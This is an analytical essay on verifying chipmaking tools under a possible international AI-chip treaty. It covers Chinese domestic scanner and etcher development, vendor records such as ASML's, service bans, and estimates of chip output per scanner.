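# Monitoring chipmaking tools that a state builds for itself, without a foreign vendor

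## What are chipmaking tools, and why would a treaty count them?

Chipmaking tools are the machines that turn blank discs of silicon into computer chips. Companies in the United States, Europe and East Asia build most of the advanced ones, and chip factories elsewhere buy from them. Several research groups have proposed international agreements that would limit the chips behind advanced AI. Any such agreement would have to cover the machines too, because a state that owns them can keep making chips after inspectors have counted its existing stock. When the machines come from abroad, outsiders can learn something from the sellers' records about where they are and how heavily they are used. When a state builds its own, outsiders have no foreign seller to ask. China is the main example, since it is trying to replace the whole foreign supply chain.

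### How a fab works

A fab is a factory that makes chips by building up layers of transistors and wiring on a wafer, a thin silicon disc that is 300 millimetres across in modern fabs. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of distinct machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

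Most of those steps belong to a cycle that the fab repeats for each layer. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, and another coats the film with a light-sensitive resist. A scanner, which is a lithography machine, then projects that layer's circuit pattern onto the resist. Developer fluid washes away part of the resist, and an etching machine cuts into the film where the resist is gone. At some stages an implanter fires ions into the silicon to change how it conducts. Measurement machines check that each new pattern lines up with the one below, and the wafer goes back for its next film. Every machine in this cycle except the scanner is a process tool.

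Chipmaking tools account for 70 to 80 percent of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab, IAPS reports, and a single machine can cost from $5–10 million to nearly $400 million. Arms-control inspectors can count the machines more easily than the chips because the machines are large, expensive and comparatively few, while chips are small and numerous.

Scanners differ mainly in the light they use. A DUV scanner sends deep ultraviolet light through a set of lenses. In the machines relevant here, that light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre). An immersion DUV scanner uses the same light but keeps a layer of purified water between the last lens and the wafer, which allows finer patterns. An EUV scanner uses extreme ultraviolet light at 13.5 nanometres, which it generates by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second with a laser. It steers this light with mirrors rather than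 lenses because almost every known material absorbs it. These details come from the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter export controls on China. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV scanners, and the Dutch government has barred their export to China since 2019. ASML also accounts for about 90 percent of immersion scanner shipments.

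A fab without EUV can still print very fine features by multi-patterning, which splits the pattern for one layer into two, three or four coarser patterns and exposes them in turn, with further processing in between. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, produced and sold "7 nm" chips in 2022 without a single EUV machine. ("7 nm" names a generation of manufacturing process and no longer matches any physical dimension on the chip; see Grunewald and Phenicie (2023), *Introduction to AI chip making in China*.) The extra exposures cost money and add defects. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than the equivalent at TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, with a yield (the share of chips that work) as low as 20 percent. Chinese firms have accepted these drawbacks, so a treaty that covered only EUV scanners would miss the machines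 on which China makes its AI chips.

### Chip production in the draft treaties

The most detailed treaty text on the subject comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the draft with commentary. Under Article VI, which covers chip production, an inspectorate, the treaty's technical body, would monitor AI chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until they reach a data centre that the state has declared. This would include monitoring high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. A plant that cannot be tracked would have to stop making AI chips until it can be.

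Article VI restricts chipmaking tools more tightly than chips. A sale of AI chips between member states would normally go through. A sale of the equipment to make them would need the consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, which would first weigh the risk that the buyer would divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues justify the difference by noting that AI chips typically last a few years, while a production line can make them for many years. They worry in particular about a state that joins, builds up a supply chain under the treaty's protection and then withdraws. For the same reason, the Council could cap annual chip production.

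The rule on equipment covers transfers "within or between Parties", so its wording covers a sale from a Chinese toolmaker to a Chinese fab. A company that built a tool for its own fab might argue that it had transferred nothing. The draft also doesn't explain how the inspectorate would learn of a sale that neither side reports, because it leaves monitoring methods to an unwritten annex. Scher and colleagues are optimistic about monitoring because the supply chain is concentrated, and they name EUV scanners as an example of a key input to monitor from the start. They concede that China has an emerging domestic supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips, but they still judge monitoring "quite feasible".

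Other proposals focus on the fab. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest on-site inspections to find out how many chips a fab makes and of what kind. Inspectors could take sample chips partway through production to check their design, and use the fab's floor area or number of lithography machines to put an upper bound on its output. Wasil and colleagues foresee that states could evade these inspections by concealing manufacturing capacity. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to hunting for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is so narrow. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists further measures, including surveillance for new fabs, limits on access to equipment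 and materials, and shutdowns that outsiders could confirm from satellite images and electricity use.

No scheme yet combines these ideas. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, three of which include fab inspections. Two others include export controls on fab equipment and caps on chip production. The paper classifies none as having both fab inspections and equipment controls, and it has no separate category for a running count of tools inside a country. Koopmanschap and Barten see no urgency here. They argue that a fab able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today, and they expect this to hold for some years. If dangerous AI came to need less computing power, smaller plants would begin to matter, and they recommend then tracking the equipment as well as the chips. Their argument is about building a whole fab in secret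 and has much less bearing on an extra machine in a known fab.

### Three routes to secret production

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford University, imagines an agreement under which each state declares its AI chips, and the machines that make them, to an international body. He then looks for every way a state could still produce chips in secret under such an agreement, and finds three.

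A state could declare its tools honestly but under-report what they produce. Baker suggests guarding against this with instruments on the tools or their power supply, checks on how much material the fab buys, and permanent inspection of what leaves the site, known as portal monitoring.

A state could also place undeclared tools in a declared fab. Inspectors would have to search for surplus machines and check the building against its declared layout for hidden rooms. They would also check the fab's purchases of both machines and materials, and portal monitoring would have to cover incoming tools and components as well as outgoing chips. Baker also raises the possibility of cameras and perimeter monitoring at the premises of suppliers that dominate their market.

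Finally, a state could build an undeclared fab. For this case, Baker relies on national technical means (intelligence that a state gathers itself from a distance, such as by satellite), the sales records of companies that supply fabs, and challenge inspections (visits to a particular site to resolve a suspicion).

In a footnote, Baker explains why the list is complete. Every chip is made by machines at some site, so if a state has truthfully reported all the sites that contain chipmaking machines, all the machines at those sites and how much they produce, it has no secret production. Chips could still go missing after they are made, in transit or from a data centre, but Baker treats that as a separate problem with its own inspections.

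The argument works as bookkeeping, but inspectors cannot tell from a declaration alone whether it is complete, because a list with one machine missing looks the same as a full one. Baker proposes overlapping several methods so that a cheat has to beat all of them. He estimates, from the record of nuclear inspections, that some combinations would catch a violation at least 90 percent of the time. He offers the scheme to show what is possible rather than as a recommendation.

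The scheme also depends on suppliers' records, because Baker would look for hidden tools and hidden fabs by checking who bought which machines. A foreign toolmaker's records are beyond the buyer's reach, but if the toolmaker is domestic, the state under inspection has authority over both the seller's records and the buyer's. Wasil and colleagues note a similar weakness in customs data, which a state can avoid by making its chips at home. The same applies to tools, since a machine that never crosses a border leaves no customs record.

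### What one scanner can make

How much a missing machine matters depends on how many chips it could produce. For a single immersion scanner that makes 7 nm chips, a rough estimate takes three steps:

wafer passes per year ÷ immersion passes per finished wafer = finished wafers per year

finished wafers per year × large chips per wafer × yield = good chips per year

A pass is one exposure of one whole wafer. According to the American Enterprise Institute, most of the scanners that Chinese buyers acquired from ASML in 2024 can print 275 to 330 wafers an hour. The institute puts the theoretical ceiling at 2.4 million passes a year per scanner, which is the lower speed multiplied by every hour in the year. Scanners stop for maintenance and wait for wafers, so the estimate here assumes that a scanner runs 80 percent of the time. The low case also assumes that it averages 150 wafers an hour in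 daily production.

A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to the same paper, and the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each on an immersion scanner. Twelve layers at two, three or four exposures each require 24, 36 or 48 immersion passes, if simpler scanners handle the other steps. The low case assumes that the immersion scanner does all 80 steps. The estimate also assumes that the chip is a large AI processor of 800 square millimetres, about 65 of which fit on a wafer. The 20 percent yield is the American Enterprise Institute's low figure for SMIC's 5 nm process, and the higher yields are assumptions.

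| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per hour | 150 (illustrative) | 275 | 330 |
| Share of the year in use (illustrative) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Wafer passes per year | 1.05 million | 1.93 million | 2.31 million |
| Immersion passes per finished wafer | 80 | 36 | 24 |
| Finished wafers per year | 13,000 | 54,000 | 96,000 |
| Large chips per wafer (illustrative) | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Yield | 20% | 40% (illustrative) | 60% (illustrative) |
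| Good large chips per year | 170,000 | 1.4 million | 3.8 million |

The estimate depends heavily on the scanner's assumed speed. At 150 wafers an hour, with the other middle-case assumptions unchanged, it would finish about 29,000 wafers a year instead of 54,000. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that the roughly 90 immersion scanners Chinese buyers acquired in 2024 could sustain "several million" 7 nm wafers. At the middle rate, 90 machines would make 4.8 million a year. The two figures agree, but both are based on the same machine speeds, so their agreement checks the arithmetic more than the facts.

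Even in the low case, one scanner can produce a lot of chips. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, has a target of 1.6 million logic dies (the processor part of an AI chip) for 2026, and in the middle case one scanner running at full capacity would cover most of that. If inspectors lost track of two or three scanners, they could miss a national programme.

The count is a weak check on declared output, though. The high case for a scanner's output is 22 times the low one, so a state could make several times what it reported on a scanner that inspectors had counted correctly. The bound is even looser for a whole country. China has several hundred immersion scanners, and 300 of them running at the middle rate could in theory print about 420 million large chips a year, more than 250 times Huawei's target. Some of that gap may come from generous assumptions, but much of it is presumably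 because many scanners make other kinds of chip and other parts of the supply chain fall short. The American Enterprise Institute counts memory and packaging as bottlenecks alongside logic. A tool count can expose a hidden machine, but to catch under-reporting, inspectors also need to know how much each machine runs and what it makes.

A scanner also cannot make chips by itself. Each exposure needs machines to coat and develop the resist, and each layer needs deposition, etching and measurement. In the middle and high cases, simpler scanners also have to print the dozens of less critical layers. If a fab has too few etching machines, its scanners sit idle and the number of etchers limits its output, so a treaty would have to count process tools as well. A secret production line is also harder to conceal because it needs the full set of machines, and the state must build or otherwise obtain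 each one.

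## What can a foreign vendor see of the tools it sells?

When a fab buys machines abroad, each vendor has a record of what it shipped and to whom. Because the machines need regular maintenance, the vendor often keeps learning about them for years. Vendors keep these records to run their businesses, not to detect cheating, and most of the records are private.

### Sales ledgers and export licences

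A sales ledger lists each machine's model, buyer and delivery address. It can show that a machine exists and where it was first delivered, but not how much the machine runs.

Outsiders have had one detailed look at toolmakers' sales records. The five largest toolmakers, which hold an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the market, gave the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party data on their sales to China from 2022 to early 2025. The five are ASML, Japan's Tokyo Electron, and the American companies Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research. The committee used the data to identify each company's 30 largest Chinese customers and track orders for individual scanner models. Chinese orders for one older immersion scanner, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for two newer models fell to zero after the Dutch government restricted them. China's share of all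 the immersion scanners ASML sold rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024. The committee's report assumes that the companies' data was accurate.

Analysts without such access have to estimate. The American Enterprise Institute's figure of about 90 immersion scanners for 2024 is ASML's worldwide sales of 129 multiplied by that 70 percent share. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* describes a count by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group, which puts Chinese chipmakers' purchases from ASML at 343 immersion scanners between 2012 and early 2026. Tom's Hardware considers the total plausible, but notes that the yearly figures cannot be confirmed from ASML's published accounts and that it is unclear how many of the more advanced machines are running.

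When a sale needs an export licence, the vendor's government also has a record of it, though this can be vaguer than the vendor's ledger. The House committee saw data on two toolmakers' applications to supply SMIC. One company had applied for 196 licences and the other for 66, and US officials had approved more than half of each company's applications. The data did not specify which items the licences covered, and the second company usually named many SMIC affiliates in the same application. Such a licence shows that a group of companies may receive equipment, but not which building any machine is in.

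### Installation, service visits and relocation

The vendor gets firmer evidence of a machine's location when its own staff install it. ASML has about 10,000 people in customer support, and their work starts with assembling each system at the fab and testing that it performs as promised. The company's staff have therefore seen the machine at the fab on a known date, whereas a ledger entry would be the same even if the buyer had left the crates in a warehouse.

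Some of these employees work permanently near the customer. ASML's *Field Service Engineer*, a job advertisement for an on-site post in Dalian, in north-eastern China, describes an engineer who diagnoses faults, replaces parts, adjusts settings and trains the customer's staff. The engineer passes problems that are too hard to a second line of support, along with work orders, field-service reports, system problem reports and any other relevant data.

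A service report can reveal a lot about one machine, including which fab it was in on a particular day and what had worn out. An engineer who examines a worn part will probably also learn how long the machine has been running. ASML's applications specialists, who tune machines to a customer's production requirements, must learn something about the manufacturing process as well. But engineers write these reports to get machines working again, so a reliable scanner will appear in them less often than one that keeps breaking down. An engineer called to one machine also isn't required to count the others in the room.

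Visits are still fairly regular. Immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and ASML often does this work on site in China. A fab that accepts the service therefore gives a foreign company at least two chances a year to check that the scanner has not been moved.

ASML also sells a relocation service. ASML plans the move, rents out the special tooling, supplies installation engineers and can refurbish the machine. If the owner orders the service, ASML learns the new address. But ASML presents the service as help a customer may want, and a fab or used-equipment dealer with skilled engineers could presumably move an older scanner without it.

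The vendor holds all these records, and the customer will have copies of some. The vendor's home government could demand them under its own law. But many of the engineers who work in Chinese fabs live in China, so Beijing could order them to keep quiet about what they see. An inspectorate would have to allow for that.

### Telemetry, software and remote control

Telemetry (operating data that a machine records and sends to someone outside the fab) could fill the gaps between visits. ASML advertises software that finds lost productivity in a customer's fab, and diagnostic methods that predict faults before they stop a machine. Software can hardly detect lost productivity without measuring how many wafers a machine processes, so telemetry could in principle include running hours and output. In its description, ASML doesn't specify how much of the data leaves the fab.

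A vendor learns less about quantity and more about purpose from software updates. ASML distributes documentation and software tools through a customer portal, so it can know which customer downloaded what. The American Enterprise Institute reports that in December 2024 the US Commerce Department restricted licences for software that could unlock settings useful for multi-patterning, the technique SMIC uses to make 7 nm chips on immersion scanners. A fab that asked for such software would reveal its plans. But it might not need to ask, because Chinese engineers have reportedly built their own tools for making 7 nm chips on older ASML equipment, according to the institute.

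Data can also flow to the machine. In May 2024 the Taipei Times (2024) carried a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, that ASML could remotely disable its EUV scanners. According to the report, ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could do this when they met to discuss what would happen if China invaded Taiwan, the home of TSMC, the largest buyer of these machines. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

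If the report is right, ASML has a working connection to its EUV scanners and can take some actions through it. The report covered only EUV machines, which ASML has never been allowed to sell to China. A Chinese fab that believed its older scanners had a similar function would have a strong reason to disconnect them.

### The 2026 dispute over a missing EUV scanner

In a series of private meetings that began in April 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's senior executives that Washington was concerned one of the company's EUV scanners might be operating in China. Bloomberg broke the story on 19 June. TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) gives a full account of what followed.

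After the April meeting, ASML gave officials in Washington a document arguing that there was no sign of any of its EUV scanners in China. Bloomberg saw a copy, which lists 314 EUV scanners in use around the world and 26 that their owners had decommissioned, none of them in China. In the document, ASML claims that it can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across the fleet, and that customers cannot remove, transport or relocate an EUV scanner without ASML because the machines need special handling.

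The physical facts support ASML's account. An EUV scanner weighs about 180 tonnes and is roughly the size of a school bus, and ASML argues that nobody could move one, let alone run it, without the company knowing. SoylentNews' *ASML denies it has ever shipped an EUV scanner to China*, which reposts a Tom's Hardware article, adds that a scanner has 100,000 components and travels only by air, on several planes.

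Senior US officials were not persuaded, and told Bloomberg anonymously that ASML was not acting in good faith. They said they had information that the company had exported EUV-related equipment to China, including special systems for transporting the scanners. They declined to show evidence, calling it too sensitive, and did not claim to have proof that a complete machine had reached China. ASML denied the accusation about exports too, saying it had never sent China any parts or equipment made specially for EUV scanners. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, notes that American officials had aired similar suspicions before without producing evidence, and that ASML was left trying to prove that something had not happened. Verdict, a business news site, reported that it was unclear what further information would settle the matter.

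The document shows how much a vendor can know about its tools. ASML could quickly account for 340 machines, apparently every EUV scanner it has delivered. No government or treaty body is known to have a comparable list for any other chipmaking tool. If the claim about connectivity is accurate, ASML would also soon notice if a scanner went offline.

The claims rest on different kinds of evidence, however. ASML can confirm the 314 working scanners through a live connection. The 26 decommissioned ones presumably no longer send data, so ASML must rely on records of where they went and what became of their parts. The officials' more specific suspicion concerned components and transport equipment, and the document's assurances about connectivity don't cover loose parts. ASML's list also could not include a scanner that ASML did not build, such as the prototype that Reuters reported in a Shenzhen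 laboratory in December 2025.

An innocent explanation is also possible. Asia Times quotes a Chinese columnist who suggests that American intelligence may have mistaken DUV equipment, or parts, for a complete EUV system during customs checks. He also thinks Washington may have been putting pressure on ASML or preparing public opinion for new export controls. He sees no motive for ASML to take the risk, since it could lose its export licences or its whole Chinese business over one illegal sale. He put that business at 33 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025. A suspicious official could draw the opposite conclusion from the same figure, that ASML has a reason to overlook violations because it wants to protect a third of its revenue.

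ASML's account is more believable than the allegation, for which there is no public evidence. Yet it did not settle the dispute, even though the dispute was between allies and concerned a very small fleet of the most closely watched machines in the industry. Officials had received a summary that the company wrote in its own defence. An inspectorate could have visited the fabs on the list, compared serial numbers, read the connection logs and followed up the disposal of the 26 retired machines, but nobody currently has the right to do all of that.

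### Working out output from spare parts

A vendor can estimate how heavily a machine is used from the spare parts it consumes, even if the machine sends no data, because some parts wear out in proportion to use. ASML says that it keeps parts close to its customers' systems and meets more than 99 percent of requests within 24 hours, so its logistics records must show in some detail what each region consumes.

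The light source is a good candidate. An immersion DUV scanner gets its light from a pulsed laser, and parts of that laser wear out after a large number of pulses. If a vendor knows how many modules a fab has replaced, it can work back to the number of wafer passes:

modules replaced × pulses per module = pulses fired

pulses fired ÷ pulses per wafer pass = wafer passes

Suppose that a fab has 20 immersion scanners and replaces 52 laser modules in a year. The figures here for module life and pulses per pass are illustrative, because the vendor holds the true ones. A scanner that prints 275 wafers an hour spends about 13 seconds on each, so assuming its laser can fire 6,000 times a second, a pass can use at most about 79,000 pulses. The middle case uses 40,000 because the laser pauses while the scanner moves between exposures and changes wafers. The last row divides by 36, the number of immersion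 passes for a 7 nm wafer in the middle case of the earlier estimate.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules replaced in the year (illustrative) | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Pulses per module (illustrative) | 20 billion | 30 billion | 40 billion |
| Pulses per wafer pass (illustrative) | 60,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| Wafer passes | 17 million | 39 million | 69 million |
| Finished 7 nm wafers, at 36 passes each | 480,000 | 1.1 million | 1.9 million |

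The high case is impossible, because twenty scanners running at 330 wafers an hour for every hour of the year would complete only 58 million passes. The number of machines therefore caps the estimate from parts at that figure.

The comparison can also expose a hidden scanner. If the same fab had declared only 12 scanners, which could complete at most 35 million passes a year, the middle estimate of 39 million would suggest that it had more. The low estimate of 17 million would not, so estimates this uncertain cannot support an accusation.

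A vendor can make a much better estimate than the one in the table. It knows the typical life of its modules, and if it gets the old ones back, it may be able to tell how many pulses each one fired. That would leave only one uncertain factor, the number of pulses per pass, which varies with the resist and the layout of the chip, both of which the customer chooses.

Counting parts works better for a fleet than for a single machine. At the middle rates, one busy scanner would use about 2.6 modules a year, so its owner would replace two in some years and three in others. Across 20 scanners, these differences mostly cancel out. The vendor also cannot tell from part counts which chips the scanners made. A wafer of older chips needs fewer immersion passes than a 7 nm wafer, so 39 million passes could mean about a million wafers of AI processors or several million wafers of chips for cars and household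 electronics.

A fab that expects scrutiny can make its scanners look less busy than they are by stockpiling modules before an agreement starts, running old ones past their normal life, having them rebuilt locally or buying copies from a domestic supplier. An inspectorate would do best to count modules when engineers fit them and to insist on the return of the old ones, which requires having either the vendor's engineers or its own staff inside the fab.

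### Gaps in the vendor's records

The customer controls the building and the network, so it can presumably cut a machine's outside connection whenever it likes. ASML says it would notice if an EUV scanner were disconnected. But the vendor can't tell remotely whether a cable broke or the customer cut the connection deliberately, so someone would have to visit to find out, and a customer that no longer depends on the vendor can refuse the visit.

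DUV scanners, which matter most in China, are harder to follow. The document ASML circulated in Washington made its claims about location and connectivity only for EUV scanners. ASML has sold far more DUV machines, some many years ago, and they are easier to run without constant help. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggests that continued servicing could extend a machine's life to 30 years. Over that time a scanner may change owners more than once.

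Machines also move between fabs without a formal sale. The House committee warns that Chinese companies can legally buy a tool for one fab and divert it to another, or use it to make more advanced chips than US regulators expected. It describes a network of chipmakers around Huawei whose ownership is hard to trace, several of which belong to the same arm of the Shenzhen city government. Four of those companies, including a toolmaker, have the same parent, so a transfer between two of them might not appear on an invoice. To make diversion harder, the committee wants toolmakers to sell only to the final user, notify the US government of each export and fit each machine with location tracking.

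Confidentiality limits what the vendor will pass on. A scanner's settings and output are among a chipmaker's most valuable secrets, and a toolmaker that serves rival chipmakers cannot be seen to leak them. Even the House committee's published report often gives combined totals for four or five toolmakers, and it describes the two sets of licence applications without naming the companies. An inspectorate might persuade vendors to confirm where their machines are, but getting data on output and process would be much harder.

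No treaty obliges a vendor to tell an inspectorate anything. The toolmakers cooperated with the House committee because it asked while Congress was considering rules that could cost them billions of dollars. A vendor's government can compel it to hand over records, but that government would act for its own purposes and might share only what suited it. China would have good reason to object if evidence against it came from a company under the authority of a rival state. It could also produce its own copies of the records and dispute the vendor's.

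### How service bans remove the observer

Several governments have restricted how vendors service the tools they sell. Since 2022, US export controls have barred American citizens and companies without a licence from supporting Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, including by servicing machines the fabs already own. Engineers from Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, which supply much of the world's equipment for deposition, etching and measurement, therefore lost regular access to the fabs that a treaty on AI chips would most need to watch.

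The Netherlands followed more slowly. *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in* (van Gerven, 2024) relayed a Bloomberg report in August 2024 that the Dutch government would not renew ASML's licences, expiring at the end of that year, to service and supply spare parts for its most advanced immersion scanners in China. Washington had reportedly threatened to stop the work itself if the Dutch and Japanese did not. ASML still kept some of its Chinese business, and CNAS reported in December 2025 that the company was still servicing machines there.

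The MATCH Act, a bill that senators from both US parties introduced in April 2026, would go further. Under the Senate version, as Zhang (2026) describes it in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, the United States would first have 150 days, with a possible extension of up to 90 more, to persuade its allies to adopt matching controls. If talks failed, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign-made equipment on its own authority. Repairs, software updates and other technical services at designated Chinese fabs would need a US licence, and officials would have a policy of refusing it.

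By early December 2026 the bill had not become law, but its chances had improved sharply. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Negotiators had also softened the servicing clause, which would now require toolmakers to get US permission to service restricted machines instead of forbidding the work outright. If officials refuse nearly every application, the clause will still effectively be a ban. The Dutch government opposes the bill, and its foreign minister told reporters in Beijing in November that he aimed to stop it from passing.

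Supporters of a service ban have serious arguments. Controls on new sales don't affect the several hundred immersion scanners that China already owns, which the American Enterprise Institute warns could run indefinitely with regular maintenance. CNAS argues that only ASML can do some of this maintenance, and that without it China's fleet would deteriorate significantly within a year. China would then have to divide its limited number of lithography engineers between maintaining old scanners and developing new ones. CNAS adds that China decided long ago to build its own tools, so restraint by foreign governments would not change that decision.

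It is uncertain how badly the fleet would suffer. CNAS attributes the estimate that scanners need ASML's attention every six months to a single expert. Critics expect Chinese companies to find ways round a ban. *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, an *Economist* article carried by Hindustan Times, cites a lithography veteran who writes under the name Lithos Graphein. He thinks the scanners would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make its own. It could hire ASML's local staff, take machines apart and study the data in them.

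A service ban would make a later treaty harder to verify. Foreign engineers would stop visiting, part orders would stop, and ASML would have no way to learn where the scanners went next. If Chinese engineers stripped some machines to repair others, even an accurate sales ledger would no longer show how many could still make chips. The ban would break what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets them vouch for an inventory without recounting it from the start. If an agreement came some years later, the inspectorate would have to find every scanner again and take China's word for what had happened in between.

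A successful ban would partly make up for the lost information, because a scanner that has stopped working needs much less watching. The worst case is a partly successful ban, where Chinese technicians keep a large share of the fleet running and nobody abroad knows which machines or how many. Governments that want to slow China's chipmaking now may still accept that risk, since no treaty is close. CNAS and the American Enterprise Institute do not weigh the loss of information in their published arguments for a ban.

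The softened MATCH Act leaves room for a compromise. US officials could allow ASML to service a scanner on condition that it reports the machine's serial number, location and running hours. This would make commercial servicing more like inspection and add little to ASML's costs. But the arrangement might not last, because Chinese fabs let foreign engineers in to get repairs and because the engineers work for a supplier. If ASML reported every visit to Washington, the fabs would have another reason to train their own engineers and buy Chinese machines.

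## How far has China come in building its own tools?

Chinese companies sell etching and deposition tools in large numbers, but their best scanners are still on trial in a few fabs. According to industry association figures in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, domestic machines made up 35 percent of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier and above the government's target of 30 percent. Since the end of 2025, the government has required fabs that add capacity to buy at least half of the new equipment from Chinese companies, so foreign vendors will know about less of the equipment in each new fab.

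### Etching, deposition and measurement

In 2025, Chinese companies' share of purchases passed 40 percent in etching and thin-film deposition and reached 25 percent in measurement, but only 18 percent in lithography. Naura, which makes etching and deposition tools, became the world's fifth-largest toolmaker by sales, ahead of KLA. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was 27 billion yuan (about $4 billion), more than four times its revenue for all of 2020. AMEC, an etching specialist, increased its revenue by more than 30 percent in 2025. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen company closely linked to Huawei, presented about 30 tools at a trade fair in March 2025, including some for etching, deposition and measurement.

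Naura and AMEC publish accounts, so their sales figures are better evidence than a product launch. But sales don't show which chips the machines make, and a fab can use domestic etchers for easier steps and foreign ones for the hardest. McGuire (2025) stated in *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to the US Congress, that American, Dutch and Japanese companies still had the entire market for the most advanced etching and deposition tools. He claimed the same for all measurement tools, which conflicts with the industry association's 25 percent figure unless he meant only the advanced ones. In March 2026, the heads of Naura and several other Chinese chip companies called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak", but they were arguing for national consolidation, which gave them a reason to emphasize the industry's weaknesses.

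The shares also cover only one year's purchases. Fabs keep their machines for a long time, so foreign tools make up a larger part of installed equipment than of equipment now on order.

Chinese toolmakers still buy some components abroad. A chipmaking tool contains vacuum pumps, radio-frequency generators, gas-delivery units, optics and precision stages, all of which are hard to make. The United States has barred its companies from supplying most Chinese toolmakers without a licence. In late 2025, McGuire reported that US allies had no equivalent rule and restricted only components made specially for controlled tools. He expected China to depend on American and allied components for years.

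### Dry scanners

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, is China's longest-established maker of dry scanners, which have air instead of water between the last lens and the wafer. In November 2026 it brought a model of its latest dry scanner to a trade fair in Shanghai. The design works with two older light sources, i-line (365 nanometres) and KrF (248 nanometres), whose wavelengths are too long for the finest patterns.

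At the fair, SMEE told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that its machines had supported the production of more than 10 million wafers at leading Chinese chipmakers, with an "effective equipment operation rate" above 92 percent. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) also reports the company's claim that more than 90 percent of the key components in its scanners for chip production are domestic.

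No independent check of these figures is public. The 90 percent could refer to the number of components or their value, and either way a scanner that lacks one imported lens cannot print anything. The wafer total may also be the work of only a few scanners. A scanner that prints 150 wafers an hour (an illustrative speed) for 92 percent of the year completes about 1.2 million passes. If SMEE counts every pass as a wafer, eight such scanners would reach 10 million in just over a year. If it counts finished wafers, each of which goes through a scanner many times, the fleet in use must be much larger.

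Earlier evidence is far less favourable to SMEE. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026 by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, found that SMEE had achieved sustained sales only of its i-line machines. Most customers used them for packaging, the stage where a factory encloses and connects finished chips. SMEE had discontinued an earlier KrF scanner because few chipmakers wanted it. In 2023, a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no manufacturer had "ever dared" to switch on a domestic scanner in its fab. Export controls may have changed customers' minds since then, but SMEE may also be exaggerating.

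A government contract from December 2025 gives a better idea of quality because it specifies what the machine must do. SMEE agreed to supply a KrF scanner with an overlay of 15 nanometres for about 110 million yuan ($16 million). Overlay is the error in position between one printed pattern and the one below it. Tom's Hardware puts the overlay of ASML's leading immersion scanners at 2.5 nanometres. SMEE itself says its overlay and speed are still catching up with those of foreign machines. Even so, a reliable dry scanner could print many of the less critical layers of a 7 nm AI chip.

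### Immersion scanners

Immersion scanners matter more for AI chips. On 27 July 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making them and planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Hartware's *China startet Serienfertigung eigener DUV-Lithographiesysteme* (2026) named the manufacturer as Yuliangsheng, a SiCarrier affiliate whose prototype SMIC had been testing since September 2025.

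That appears to have been wrong. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, identifies the company as Shanghai Aishengna, which has taken over teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Two state-owned shareholders set it up in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital. The company has no website and has published nothing about its operations. Company and recruitment records show it shares an address with Yuliangsheng, which may explain the confusion.

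Reports also differ on how far Aishengna has got. Reuters reported that deliveries to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT were planned for later in 2026. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the company had already delivered its first five machines and that fabs were validating them. None of the companies has confirmed either version. Reuters used the term "mass-producing", but *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026), also in DIGITIMES, uses the more accurate phrase "limited commercial deployment".

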